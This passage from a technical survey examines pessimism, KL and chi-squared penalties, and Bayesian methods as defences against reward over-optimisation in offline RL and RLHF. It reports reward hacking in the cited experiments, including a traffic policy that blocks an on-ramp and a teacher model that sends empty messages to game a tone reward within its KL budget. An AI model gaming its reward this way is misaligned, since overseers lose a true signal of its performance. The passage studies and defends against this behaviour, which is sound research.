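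Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, get a lower estimate without calculating any uncertainty. Their method, CQL, fits a function $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the policy. The usual loss is the squared prediction error on the data. CQL adds a term that pushes $Q$ down on the actions the new policy prefers and up on the actions in the data:

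$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big].$$

With a single step and unlimited data, the target averages $r(a)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(a)=r(a)-\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}-1\Big),\qquad \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[Q(a)]=J(\pi)-\alpha\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

CQL therefore lowers a policy's value by a multiple of its chi-squared divergence from the data policy, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also observes. This divergence is one less than the square of the coverage coefficient, so the penalty is larger for actions that are rarer in the data. In the three-action example with the overrated $c$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the penalty is 10 points for always playing $c$ and 0.09 for always playing $b$. The policy with the highest estimated value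 after the penalty plays $b$ 98% of the time and $c$ 2% of the time, and its true value is 0.78.

The lower estimate applies to the policy's average value, not to each action. If the policy chooses an action less often than the data policy did, that action gets a score above its true reward. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with limited data, the average is still a valid lower estimate if $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as data accumulate. For simplicity, their proof assumes that the data policy gives every action some probability in every situation in the data, so the proof leaves out actions that nobody has tried.

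In experiments, CQL often earned two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods. It was also the only method tested that beat plain imitation on several datasets of human demonstrations. But its penalty still ties the policy to the data, including bad data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that on two simulated robots, CQL did worse as more of the expert data was replaced with random behaviour. An uncertainty-aware method should suffer less, because random trials don't make it less certain about the expert's actions.

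Pessimism also addresses only some of the reasons why offline methods fall short. Park, Frans and colleagues did 15,488 training runs on eight simulated tasks for *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* They found that how an algorithm turned its value estimates into a policy often affected performance more than how it learned them. On one walking task with 10 million transitions, the same value-learning method scored 191 when the policy imitated the data with more weight on good actions, and 425 when the policy directly maximised the estimated values while staying near the data. In the regret decomposition, this loss belongs to $\eta$, the shortfall from imperfect optimisation, and no penalty for uncertainty reduces it. Policies also often failed in situations that the training data didn't contain.

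### Pessimism about a reward learned from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply pessimism to learned rewards. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and a reward linear in $d$ known features. They prove that, for any number of comparisons $n$ above one, optimising the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 on some problems. On the same problems, a pessimistic version has regret of order $\sqrt{(d+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

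Plain optimisation can fail when one comparison in a dataset is between $b$ and $c$ and all the others are between $a$ and $b$. Suppose the true rewards of $b$ and $c$ are 0.8 and 0. The labeller then picks $c$ 31% of the time. When that happens, the best fit gives $c$ the highest score that the limits on the model allow, because no other comparison involves $c$. Training then picks $c$, which loses 0.8 relative to $b$. The expected regret is therefore at least about 0.25, and more comparisons between $a$ and $b$ don't reduce it. If a fixed share of the comparisons involved $c$, the problem would disappear as the dataset grew.

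The pessimistic version considers every weight vector that fits the data about as well as the best one, and scores a policy by the worst of them. With $\hat\theta$ for the fitted weights, $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the policy's average features and $\nu$ for a fixed reference point, this gives

$$\underline J(\pi)=\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-\nu)-\kappa\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi-\nu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar\phi_\pi-\nu)},\qquad \kappa\propto\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

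Here $\Sigma$ is the average outer product of the feature differences within the compared pairs. Because the reward's zero point is unknown, the estimate measures how much better the policy is than the reference.

In the example, if $b$ is the reference and each action has its own feature, the square root for $c$ is exactly $\sqrt n$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in $\kappa$. The penalty for $c$ therefore never shrinks, however many comparisons of $a$ and $b$ are collected, while the penalty for $a$ goes to zero. As a result, the pessimistic policy stays with $b$.

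The guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the best policy's features. It also treats the features as fixed, whereas developers normally train the whole reward model. Even when both conditions hold, the bound can be loose. With $d = 4{,}096$ features and $n = 100{,}000$ comparisons, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.2 before any constants or coverage factors.

### Staying where the reward model has data

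Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, apply pessimism to full-size reward models. Their method, BSPO, checks whether each token could plausibly have come next in the reward model's training data. They give the reward model a second output that predicts the next token of the training responses, and call a token *supported* if its predicted probability $\beta$ is above zero. In practice they use a threshold, usually 0.0001, because a language model gives every token some probability.

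During training, a value function estimates the final reward of an unfinished response. BSPO gives the lowest possible value to any text that has just added an unsupported token:

$$Q_\beta^\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{the usual estimate}&\text{if }\beta(a\mid s)>0,\\ Q_{\min}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A policy that uses only supported tokens has the same values as it would under ordinary training. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact optimisation, the method improves the policy at every step until it reaches the best supported policy.

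The first experiment tested whether support predicts the reward model's accuracy. As in other reward-hacking experiments, a larger reward model stood in for human judgement. Each response produced during training was paired with the starting policy's response to the same prompt. The smaller model picked the better response 75.9% of the time when the response from training contained only supported tokens, and 58.1% of the time when it contained an unsupported token. In two repetitions, the accuracies were 71.6% against 62.3% and 74.8% against 59.0%. Part of the gap may come from other changes in the responses, because unsupported responses became more common as training went on and longer responses have more chances to include a rare token.

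In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled 30,000 comparisons. Reward models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters learned from these labels, and a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against each. Under BSPO, the gold reward kept rising with all three reward models and ended higher than under any of the five alternatives. Most of the alternatives showed reward hacking, including two that combined four reward models, one by penalising disagreement and the other by taking the lowest score.

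In a further test, the reward model was trained on an existing preference dataset and GPT-4o judged the results. The policy from ordinary training won 50.8% of comparisons against the starting policy after 79 steps and 46.8% after 158. The win rates were 53.2% and 51.8% when training used the lowest of several reward models' scores, and 57.5% and 61.5% with BSPO. BSPO also remained effective with random errors in 15% of the labels. Thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.000001 worked about equally well, but thresholds ten times above or below that range slowed improvement.

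The theorem guarantees less than these results suggest. "Best" means best according to the reward used in training, so the guarantee applies to the true reward only if the reward model is accurate on supported responses. A great many responses are supported. For example, a 53-token summary in which every token has a probability of 1% counts as supported, although its probability under the training distribution is $10^{-106}$. In the three-action example, the data policy plays $c$ one time in 1,000, which is above the usual threshold, so BSPO would treat $c$ as supported and converge to it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model and that unfamiliar prompts may have no supported response at all.

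### From accurate rewards to accurate uncertainty

Pessimism removes overestimates from the regret bound, but a proof still has to know how large they can be. For the lower estimate to be valid, the penalty must satisfy

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\le\Gamma(\pi)\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi.$$

This is still an off-policy condition. If the penalty is the same $\varepsilon$ for every policy, the condition is the overestimation half of the original one. If the penalty varies, the reward model can be badly wrong about a policy as long as the penalty for that policy is large enough to cover the error, so the condition now applies to the uncertainty estimates rather than to the reward model's accuracy.

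This is an improvement because developers can always satisfy the condition by making the penalty large. But a large penalty hurts performance, since a policy that avoids everything uncertain does little more than imitate the data. To do better, developers need a penalty that is large only where the reward model is wrong.

Counts provide such a penalty when there are a few separate actions, but almost every response to a prompt is new. A common substitute is an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Disagreement among the models measures uncertainty. Dai and colleagues warn that all the models can make the same mistake on unfamiliar responses. In the dose example of Bastani and colleagues, an ensemble of straight lines fitted to unlimited data would all make the same wrong prediction.

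Pessimism also does not protect against consistent errors in the labels, because the penalty accounts only for uncertainty from limited data. After 10,000 labels on an answer that labellers consistently overrate, the square-root penalty is only 0.01, so a pessimistic learner will still choose the answer.

### Averaging over possible environments

Pessimism prepares for the worst environment that fits the data. A Bayesian method weighs all the environments that fit by their probability and maximises the average:

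$$\max_\pi\min_{m\in\mathcal M_D}J(\pi,m)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{m\sim P(m\mid D)}\big[J(\pi,m)\big],$$

where $\mathcal M_D$ is the set of environments consistent with the dataset $D$.

If the prior is right, averaging solves the optimiser's curse without any penalty. The learner's choice of policy depends only on the data, so its estimate for the chosen policy has no bias on average over the environments that the prior describes:

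$$\mathbb E\Big[J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})-\mathbb E\big[J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})\mid D\big]\Big]=0.$$

Each label in the three-action example can be treated as a success or a failure. If the prior makes all success rates equally likely, one success gives $c$ an expected reward of 0.67, and the learner picks $b$, whose expected reward is 0.79. If the prior instead has a mean success rate of 80% (a Beta distribution with parameters 4 and 1), the expected rewards are 0.83 for $c$ and 0.80 for $b$, and the learner picks $c$. The data are the same in both cases, so the prior alone determines whether the method avoids the mistake.

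Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, argue that conservatism misses opportunities when the data are poor. In their example, an agent will play a two-armed slot machine 100 times. The dataset contains only plays of the first arm, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent never tries the second arm, whereas a Bayesian agent tries it for a while and then settles on whichever arm seems better.

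Suppose the agent plays the unknown arm ten times and then keeps playing whichever arm has the higher expected payoff. If all payout rates for the unknown arm are equally likely, the agent wins 60 times on average, compared with 50 for the pessimist. If the unknown arm never pays, the agent wins 45 times on average.

Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains an ensemble of models of the environment and a policy with memory, which practises in environments drawn from the ensemble. Without a penalty, overestimated values become the main danger, and NEUBAY limits them by simulating far ahead. The estimate of an action's value after $H$ simulated steps is

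$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1}+\gamma^H\hat Q .$$

The last term is the most prone to overestimation. With $\gamma=0.99$, its weight is 0.95 after five steps and 0.007 after 500. But long simulations accumulate errors of their own, so NEUBAY stops a simulation when the ensemble's predictions differ too much. It therefore uses uncertainty to decide how long to simulate rather than how much to subtract from the reward.

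On 33 benchmark datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading conservative algorithms and set new records on seven. It did best on low-quality datasets and on medium-quality ones with moderate coverage. Versions that simulated only a few steps failed because they severely overestimated values. The case against conservatism applies to policies that will keep learning. Ni accepts in a companion essay, *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience* (2026), that conservatism is right for a policy that must be deployed without further learning, and that trying unfamiliar actions may be unacceptable in healthcare or finance.

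Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a Bayesian method for a different purpose, to forecast how a policy will perform in the real environment. They object that supposedly offline algorithms usually rely on trials in that environment to choose their settings, including the strength of any penalty. Their method, SOReL, runs a policy in many environments drawn from the posterior and uses the median return as the forecast. A wide spread of returns indicates that the forecast is unreliable. On simulated robots, the forecasts' average error was less than a quarter that of an established estimation method. Fellows and colleagues note that conservative algorithms can still achieve higher returns on standard benchmarks, whose datasets contain a narrow range of behaviour.

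They also prove that regret shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ recorded transitions, the best possible rate for such problems. The proof bounds regret by the expected KL divergence between the true environment and the models in the posterior. It relies on standard regularity conditions, under which the posterior concentrates on the truth as data accumulate. These conditions normally require the data to be informative about every parameter of the model, so the proof still assumes a form of coverage, through a condition on the model class.

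Instead of the condition on penalties, Bayesian methods need a sensible prior and a posterior that gives weight to something close to the true environment. An ensemble only approximates that posterior, and its members can share an error, as they can in a pessimistic method. The slot-machine agent also needs to see its real winnings and survive the bad plays, whereas training against a frozen reward model provides no feedback about the true reward.

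## Penalties for moving away from a reference policy

Most developers of language models have no usable estimate of their reward model's uncertainty, so they use the proximal form of pessimism, which penalizes the reward by $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy. Before training starts, they can check the reward model's accuracy on the reference policy's own responses. They hope the reward model will be similarly accurate on the responses of a policy that stays close to the reference.

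### What the KL penalty guarantees

Take a single prompt, and let $e(y)=\hat r(y)-r(y)$ be the reward model's error on response $y$. Then for every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[e]\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\ln\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\exp(e/\beta)\big].$$

To prove this, compare $\pi$ with the policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(e/\beta)$ and use the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. As before, an exactly trained policy scores at least as well as the reference policy after the penalty. Together these give

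$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{run}})\;\ge\;J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\Big\{\beta\ln\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[\exp(e/\beta)\big]-\mathbb E_{\mathrm{ref}}[e]\Big\}.$$

The quantity in braces depends only on the reward model's errors on the reference policy's responses. Closeness to the reference policy therefore turns accuracy on that known policy into a guarantee for a policy that nobody has seen yet, with the reference policy as the comparator. However, the exponential can give overrated responses very large weights. A response that the model overrates by one point gets a weight of $\exp(1/\beta)$, which is 148 for $\beta=0.2$ and 485 million for $\beta=0.05$.

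In the three-action example, suppose the data policy is the reference and the reward model overrates $c$, with an average error of 0.001. At $\beta=0.2$ the quantity in braces is 0.03, so training can do little harm. At $\beta=0.05$ it is 0.65, which exceeds the reference policy's value of 0.62, so the guarantee is useless. The trained policy's true value is 0.64 at $\beta=0.2$ and 0.52 at $\beta=0.05$.

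### Average log-ratios and large ratios

KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so it grows slowly as the density ratio increases. Always playing $c$ has a KL divergence of $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), although the density ratio is 1,000 and the chi-squared divergence is 999. Always playing $b$ has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 9.1. The penalty for the bad action, $c$, is therefore 3 times the penalty for the good action, $b$, under KL and 110 times under chi-squared.

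Occasional misbehaviour gives an even smaller KL divergence. A policy that plays $c$ 10% of the time and otherwise copies the reference has a KL divergence of 0.37 nats, about a sixth of that of a policy that always plays $b$. But its chi-squared divergence is 9.8, slightly more than the other policy's.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes a related point about models that learn from automatic checks of their answers. A small KL divergence from the reference policy limits how much the probability of exploiting the checker can change, so the new probability is small only if the reference policy's was small too. But a small reference probability doesn't guarantee a small new one. If the reference policy does something once in a billion responses, a KL budget of 1 nat lets the new policy do it up to 6% of the time, and a budget of 10 nats up to 52%.

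Huang and colleagues compare the largest density ratios allowed by a KL penalty alone and by a KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty of the same strength added. For true rewards between 0 and $R$, the added penalty lowers the limit from about $\exp(R/\beta)$ to the order of $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit falls from about 485 million to the order of 21.

In the three-action example with $\beta=0.05$, the policy plays $c$ 32% of the time under the KL penalty alone. Adding the chi-squared penalty lowers this to 0.7% and raises the true value from 0.52 to 0.66. The highest true value with KL alone is 0.67 at any penalty strength, while the combined penalty reaches 0.78 at $\beta=0.01$.

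### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The quantity in braces is infinite for some errors, however strong the penalty is. A random quantity $X$ is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that $\exp(sx)\,P(X>x)$ grows without limit for every $s>0$. Financial returns are a familiar example.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, suppose that the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. They prove that for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget has a learned value above the target. To construct it, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The learned value rises by roughly $c$ or more, because each of these rare responses scores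 at least $t$. The cost is about

$$\frac ct\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(\hat r>t)}.$$

Suppose the chance that a score exceeds $t$ under the reference policy is $t^{-3}$. Raising the mean score by 10 then requires a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats if the new policy adds probability to scores above 10,000, and about 0.0003 nats if it adds probability to scores above a million. If scores followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the same increase would require at least 7.6 nats. If they followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it would require at least 50 nats.

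With the threshold at 10,000, this policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy on 999 responses out of 1,000. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, its true value can differ from the reference policy's by at most 0.001. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity approaches its average under the reference policy as the KL divergence goes to zero. When the true reward is light-tailed and only the errors are heavy-tailed, the learned value can therefore grow without limit while the true value ends up no higher than the reference policy's.

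Kwa and colleagues find the same problem without a KL penalty, in a method that keeps only responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the kept responses falls back to its starting level as the threshold rises, because a very high learned reward almost always comes from a very large error.

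Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are also independent of the true reward. The best policy under the penalty weights each response by

$$\exp(\hat r/\beta)=\exp(r/\beta)\,\exp(e/\beta),$$

and independence lets the two factors act separately. True rewards then have the same distribution as if the reward model made no errors at all. The errors use up some of the KL budget but do no other harm. Weakening the penalty raises the true value, without limit if the true reward has no upper limit.

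Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker ones that sound sufficient can fail. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact about very good and very bad responses, but for true rewards between −1 and 1 it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of true reward. Yet nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre responses with lucky errors, so selecting for high scores never pushes the average true reward much above 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but selection favours the top of the noisy range, so the limit is 1.)

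Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. The scores of random token sequences also looked light-tailed for one model but were ambiguous for the other. A search for texts with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, because Llama assigns that text a log-probability of about −1,340.

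These tests covered small reward models from 2023 and don't rule out rare texts with enormous scores. The theorem shows only that harmful policies exist. A training run is unlikely to sample a response with a probability of one in a trillion, so it would have to reach such responses gradually, through similar ones that also score well.

If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the falls in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between errors and true rewards caused those falls. They also think the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

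### Rare errors when rewards are bounded

Clipping the learned reward to a fixed range rules out heavy tails and makes the quantity in braces finite, though it can still be large. Clipping has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both fall below the clipping range.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, arrive at the same expression while working on a different problem. Their method forecasts the policy that reinforcement learning would produce for a new reward, by combining policies already trained on other rewards. Every combination is optimal for some implicit reward. Let $\delta$ be the new reward minus that implicit one. The KL divergence of the forecast policy from the policy that exact training would produce is

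$$\ln\mathbb E\big[\exp(\delta/\beta)\big]-\frac{\mathbb E[\delta]}\beta\;\approx\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\delta)}{2\beta^2},$$

where the averages run over the forecast policy's responses. Multiplied by $\beta$, the left-hand side has the same form as the quantity in braces.

Under the approximation, a small average squared error appears to be enough, and Hamidieh and colleagues use a score of that kind to judge in advance which rewards their method can handle. They warn in an appendix that the score can fail badly when the sample misses a rare exploit, because the exploit can dominate the exponential average without changing the score.

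Suppose $\beta=0.05$ and $\delta$ is zero except on one response in a million, where it is 1. The approximation gives 0.0002 nats, but the exact value is 6.2 nats. A sample of 10,000 responses misses the exploit 99% of the time.

Hamidieh and colleagues prove a guarantee that excludes this case, but it requires the off-policy condition in its strongest form, with $|\delta|\le\varepsilon$ on every response, up to a constant for each prompt. The divergence is then at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta^2)$. Applied to a learned reward, the same argument limits the loss relative to the reference policy to $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$, which is 0.025 when both $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ are 0.05.

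### Learned rewards that correlate with the true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require less accuracy and use a stronger penalty. They call a learned or hand-written stand-in for the true reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $\omega$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy encounters. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. If a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1-\varepsilon$, so a learned reward with a small error qualifies.

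Write $d_\pi$ for the discounted frequencies $f_\pi$ from the geometric account of Goodhart's law, rescaled to sum to one, and let $J$ be the average reward under that distribution. Let $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1\omega\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\omega^2)\,\chi^2(d_\pi\|d_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

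for any policy that never does something the reference policy never does.

The proof rescales the true and learned rewards to $Z$ and $\hat Z$, which have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The part of $\hat Z$ that $Z$ doesn't explain, $\hat Z-\omega Z$, then has variance $1-\omega^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can raise the average of this part by at most the square root in the formula. Any further gain in learned reward must come from the true reward.

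In the three-action example with the overrated $c$, the correlation is 0.87. For the policy that always plays $b$, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.11 over the reference policy, and the actual gain is 0.18. For the policy that always plays $c$, it guarantees a loss of at most 0.68, and the actual loss is 0.62. Maximising the lower bound gives a policy that plays $b$ 97% of the time and $c$ 3%, with a true value of 0.78.

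But developers have to estimate $\omega$ from true rewards on the reference policy's behaviour. If their sample contains no $c$, the estimated correlation is 1, so the penalty is zero and training picks $c$.

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as getting a lower true reward than the reference policy, and their bound rules this out whenever its right-hand side is positive. But the bound doesn't guarantee improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, they construct a problem in which no policy makes the right-hand side positive, even though some policy improves both the true and proxy rewards.

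The divergence covers the situations an agent visits because small changes in its behaviour at each step can add up to a large change in where it spends its time. Suppose an agent in a good situation has a 1% chance per step of moving to a bad one, from which it can't return. Doubling that chance adds only 0.004 nats of divergence for each step in the good situation. With a discount factor of 0.99, though, it cuts the share of discounted time the agent spends there from 50% to 34%. If the learned reward wrongly ranks the bad situation above the good one, this change increases the agent's learned reward.

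Laidlaw and colleagues use this construction to prove that no penalty in a very broad class can guarantee improvement if it compares only action probabilities. Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited situations for a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, but the two can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

The experiments cover five tasks. The traffic task uses a hand-written reward, average speed, instead of a learned one. A policy trained without a penalty raises average speed by blocking a motorway on-ramp, so that cars already on the motorway move freely while cars on the ramp wait forever. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose scores in thousands.

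| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visited situations and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
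| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The biggest difference was in insulin dosing, where the KL penalty on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step kept its actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. On the pandemic task, a KL penalty on visited situations alone did best, at −10.24, so chi-squared wasn't always the better measure.

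The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the true reward. GPT-4o mini also compared the trained policies with the reference policy. With the chi-squared penalty, the win rates ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% over the five runs. With the KL penalty, they ranged from 11.9% to 53.8%, because one run ended in reward hacking.

These figures make every penalty look better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the strength that scored best on the true reward. Developers can't choose the strength that way when the true reward is hidden, and a wrong choice can perform much worse. In the traffic task, the best chi-squared coefficient gave −1.15, but a quarter of that coefficient gave −54.35.

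### When the reference policy is an imitation

So far we have assumed that the reference policy behaves acceptably. In practice, a language model's reference policy is a learned imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that closeness to an imitation is little evidence of closeness to the people it imitates.

Suppose a person never takes some action, and an imitation of that person takes it with a probability of 0.5%. The divergence from person to imitation is only 0.005 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training measure. A policy identical to the imitation has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

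A careful imitator can't avoid such probabilities in unfamiliar situations, since it has no evidence about what the person would do there. Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which favours short programs as AIXI does but whose candidates are models of the person. The argument uses twins, like the dogmatic prior. Take an event $E$ that has never happened before. Each candidate has a twin that switches, once $E$ happens, to a policy that earns nearly the maximum learned reward. The twin's program is longer by about

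$$\Delta=K(E)+K(U)+K(v)+d$$

bits. Here $K$ is the shortest program length, as in the safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs, $U$ is the reward to be maximised, $v$ stands for a number that fixes how near the maximum the policy must get, and $d$ is a constant. Until $E$ happens, no data can separate a candidate from its twin.

The twins hold at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's belief. A policy that waits for $E$ and then maximises reward therefore has a KL divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\,\Delta$ nats, from the imitator. If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the divergence over the rest of the agent's life is at most 69 nats, which averages 0.00007 nats per action over a million actions.

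More demonstrations help very little. They help only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

The argument assumes an ideal imitator that no computer can run. It also assumes that the agent is capable enough to find a near-optimal policy, that this policy has a short description, and that a simple new event occurs. The conclusion is worrying only if near-maximal learned reward is harmful, a premise Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work on imperfect rewards.

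They tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral-8x7B, which served as both the imitation and the starting point for training. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. They limited the KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token episode. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to send empty messages, because these led to empty replies, which the scoring model rated as neutral and which reliably earned half a point each.

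The first few empty messages used most of the divergence budget. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to more empty messages, so continuing to send them added almost no divergence. Longer episodes with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of empty messages, so a low divergence per token does not prevent this behavior. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 10-nat policy 85% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

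Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations ($e^{10}\approx22{,}000$) contains a teacher who keeps silent like this, and infer that the policy is further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. The inference rests on a guess about the training data. The experiment does show that a policy can incur a one-time penalty for entering a simple pattern and little further penalty for staying in it, but it doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple in general.

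### Defences that survive

Cohen and colleagues propose to fix this by changing the imitator. A *pessimistic* imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three models give a safe action probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 and a risky one 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05. The imitator takes the safe action with probability 0.80 and the risky one with probability 0.05, and with the remaining probability of 0.15 it asks the person for help.

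If the true model of the person, $\tau$, is in the set, the imitator $\nu$ never gives an action more probability than the person would, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\nu)\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau).$$

Limiting the distance from the imitator then also limits the distance from the person, and an action the person would never take stays impossible. If the set of models is large enough and the true model was among the original candidates, the true model stays in the set forever with high probability. The probability of asking for help goes to zero over time.

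Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble, the obvious candidate, where a catastrophe is possible, because it may leave out a plausible model. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour may limit what a very capable system can achieve.

A chi-squared limit helps with an ordinary imitator too, because it restricts how much a policy can increase small probabilities. If the imitator does something with probability $p$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the new policy does it with probability at most $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,p}$. For $p$ of one in a billion and a chi-squared divergence of 9, that bound is one in 10,000. A KL limit of 2.3 nats, which is equally loose for a policy that always plays $b$, allows a probability of 13%. But density ratios multiply over a long response, so a chi-squared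 limit on a whole conversation would also block most useful changes. Nor does a chi-squared limit prevent bad behaviour that the imitator already shows often.

Switching to another measure of distance can also make things worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the learned reward, even when the reference policy perfectly imitates a trusted person.

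*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty only limits the damage from a faulty reward, and that correcting the reward itself is preferable. It also notes that some recent large training runs with rule-based rewards succeeded without a KL penalty.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards policies where the objective is flat, on the theory that reward models are more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty across its experiments with language models. Moving the KL penalty's reference policy during training also led to flatter regions with more accurate rewards, which may explain why this change accounted for so much of the improvement in Ackermann and colleagues' reweighting experiments. *Verifier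 Errors in RLVR* notes that the theory linking flatness to accuracy assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, so the evidence for language models is experimental.
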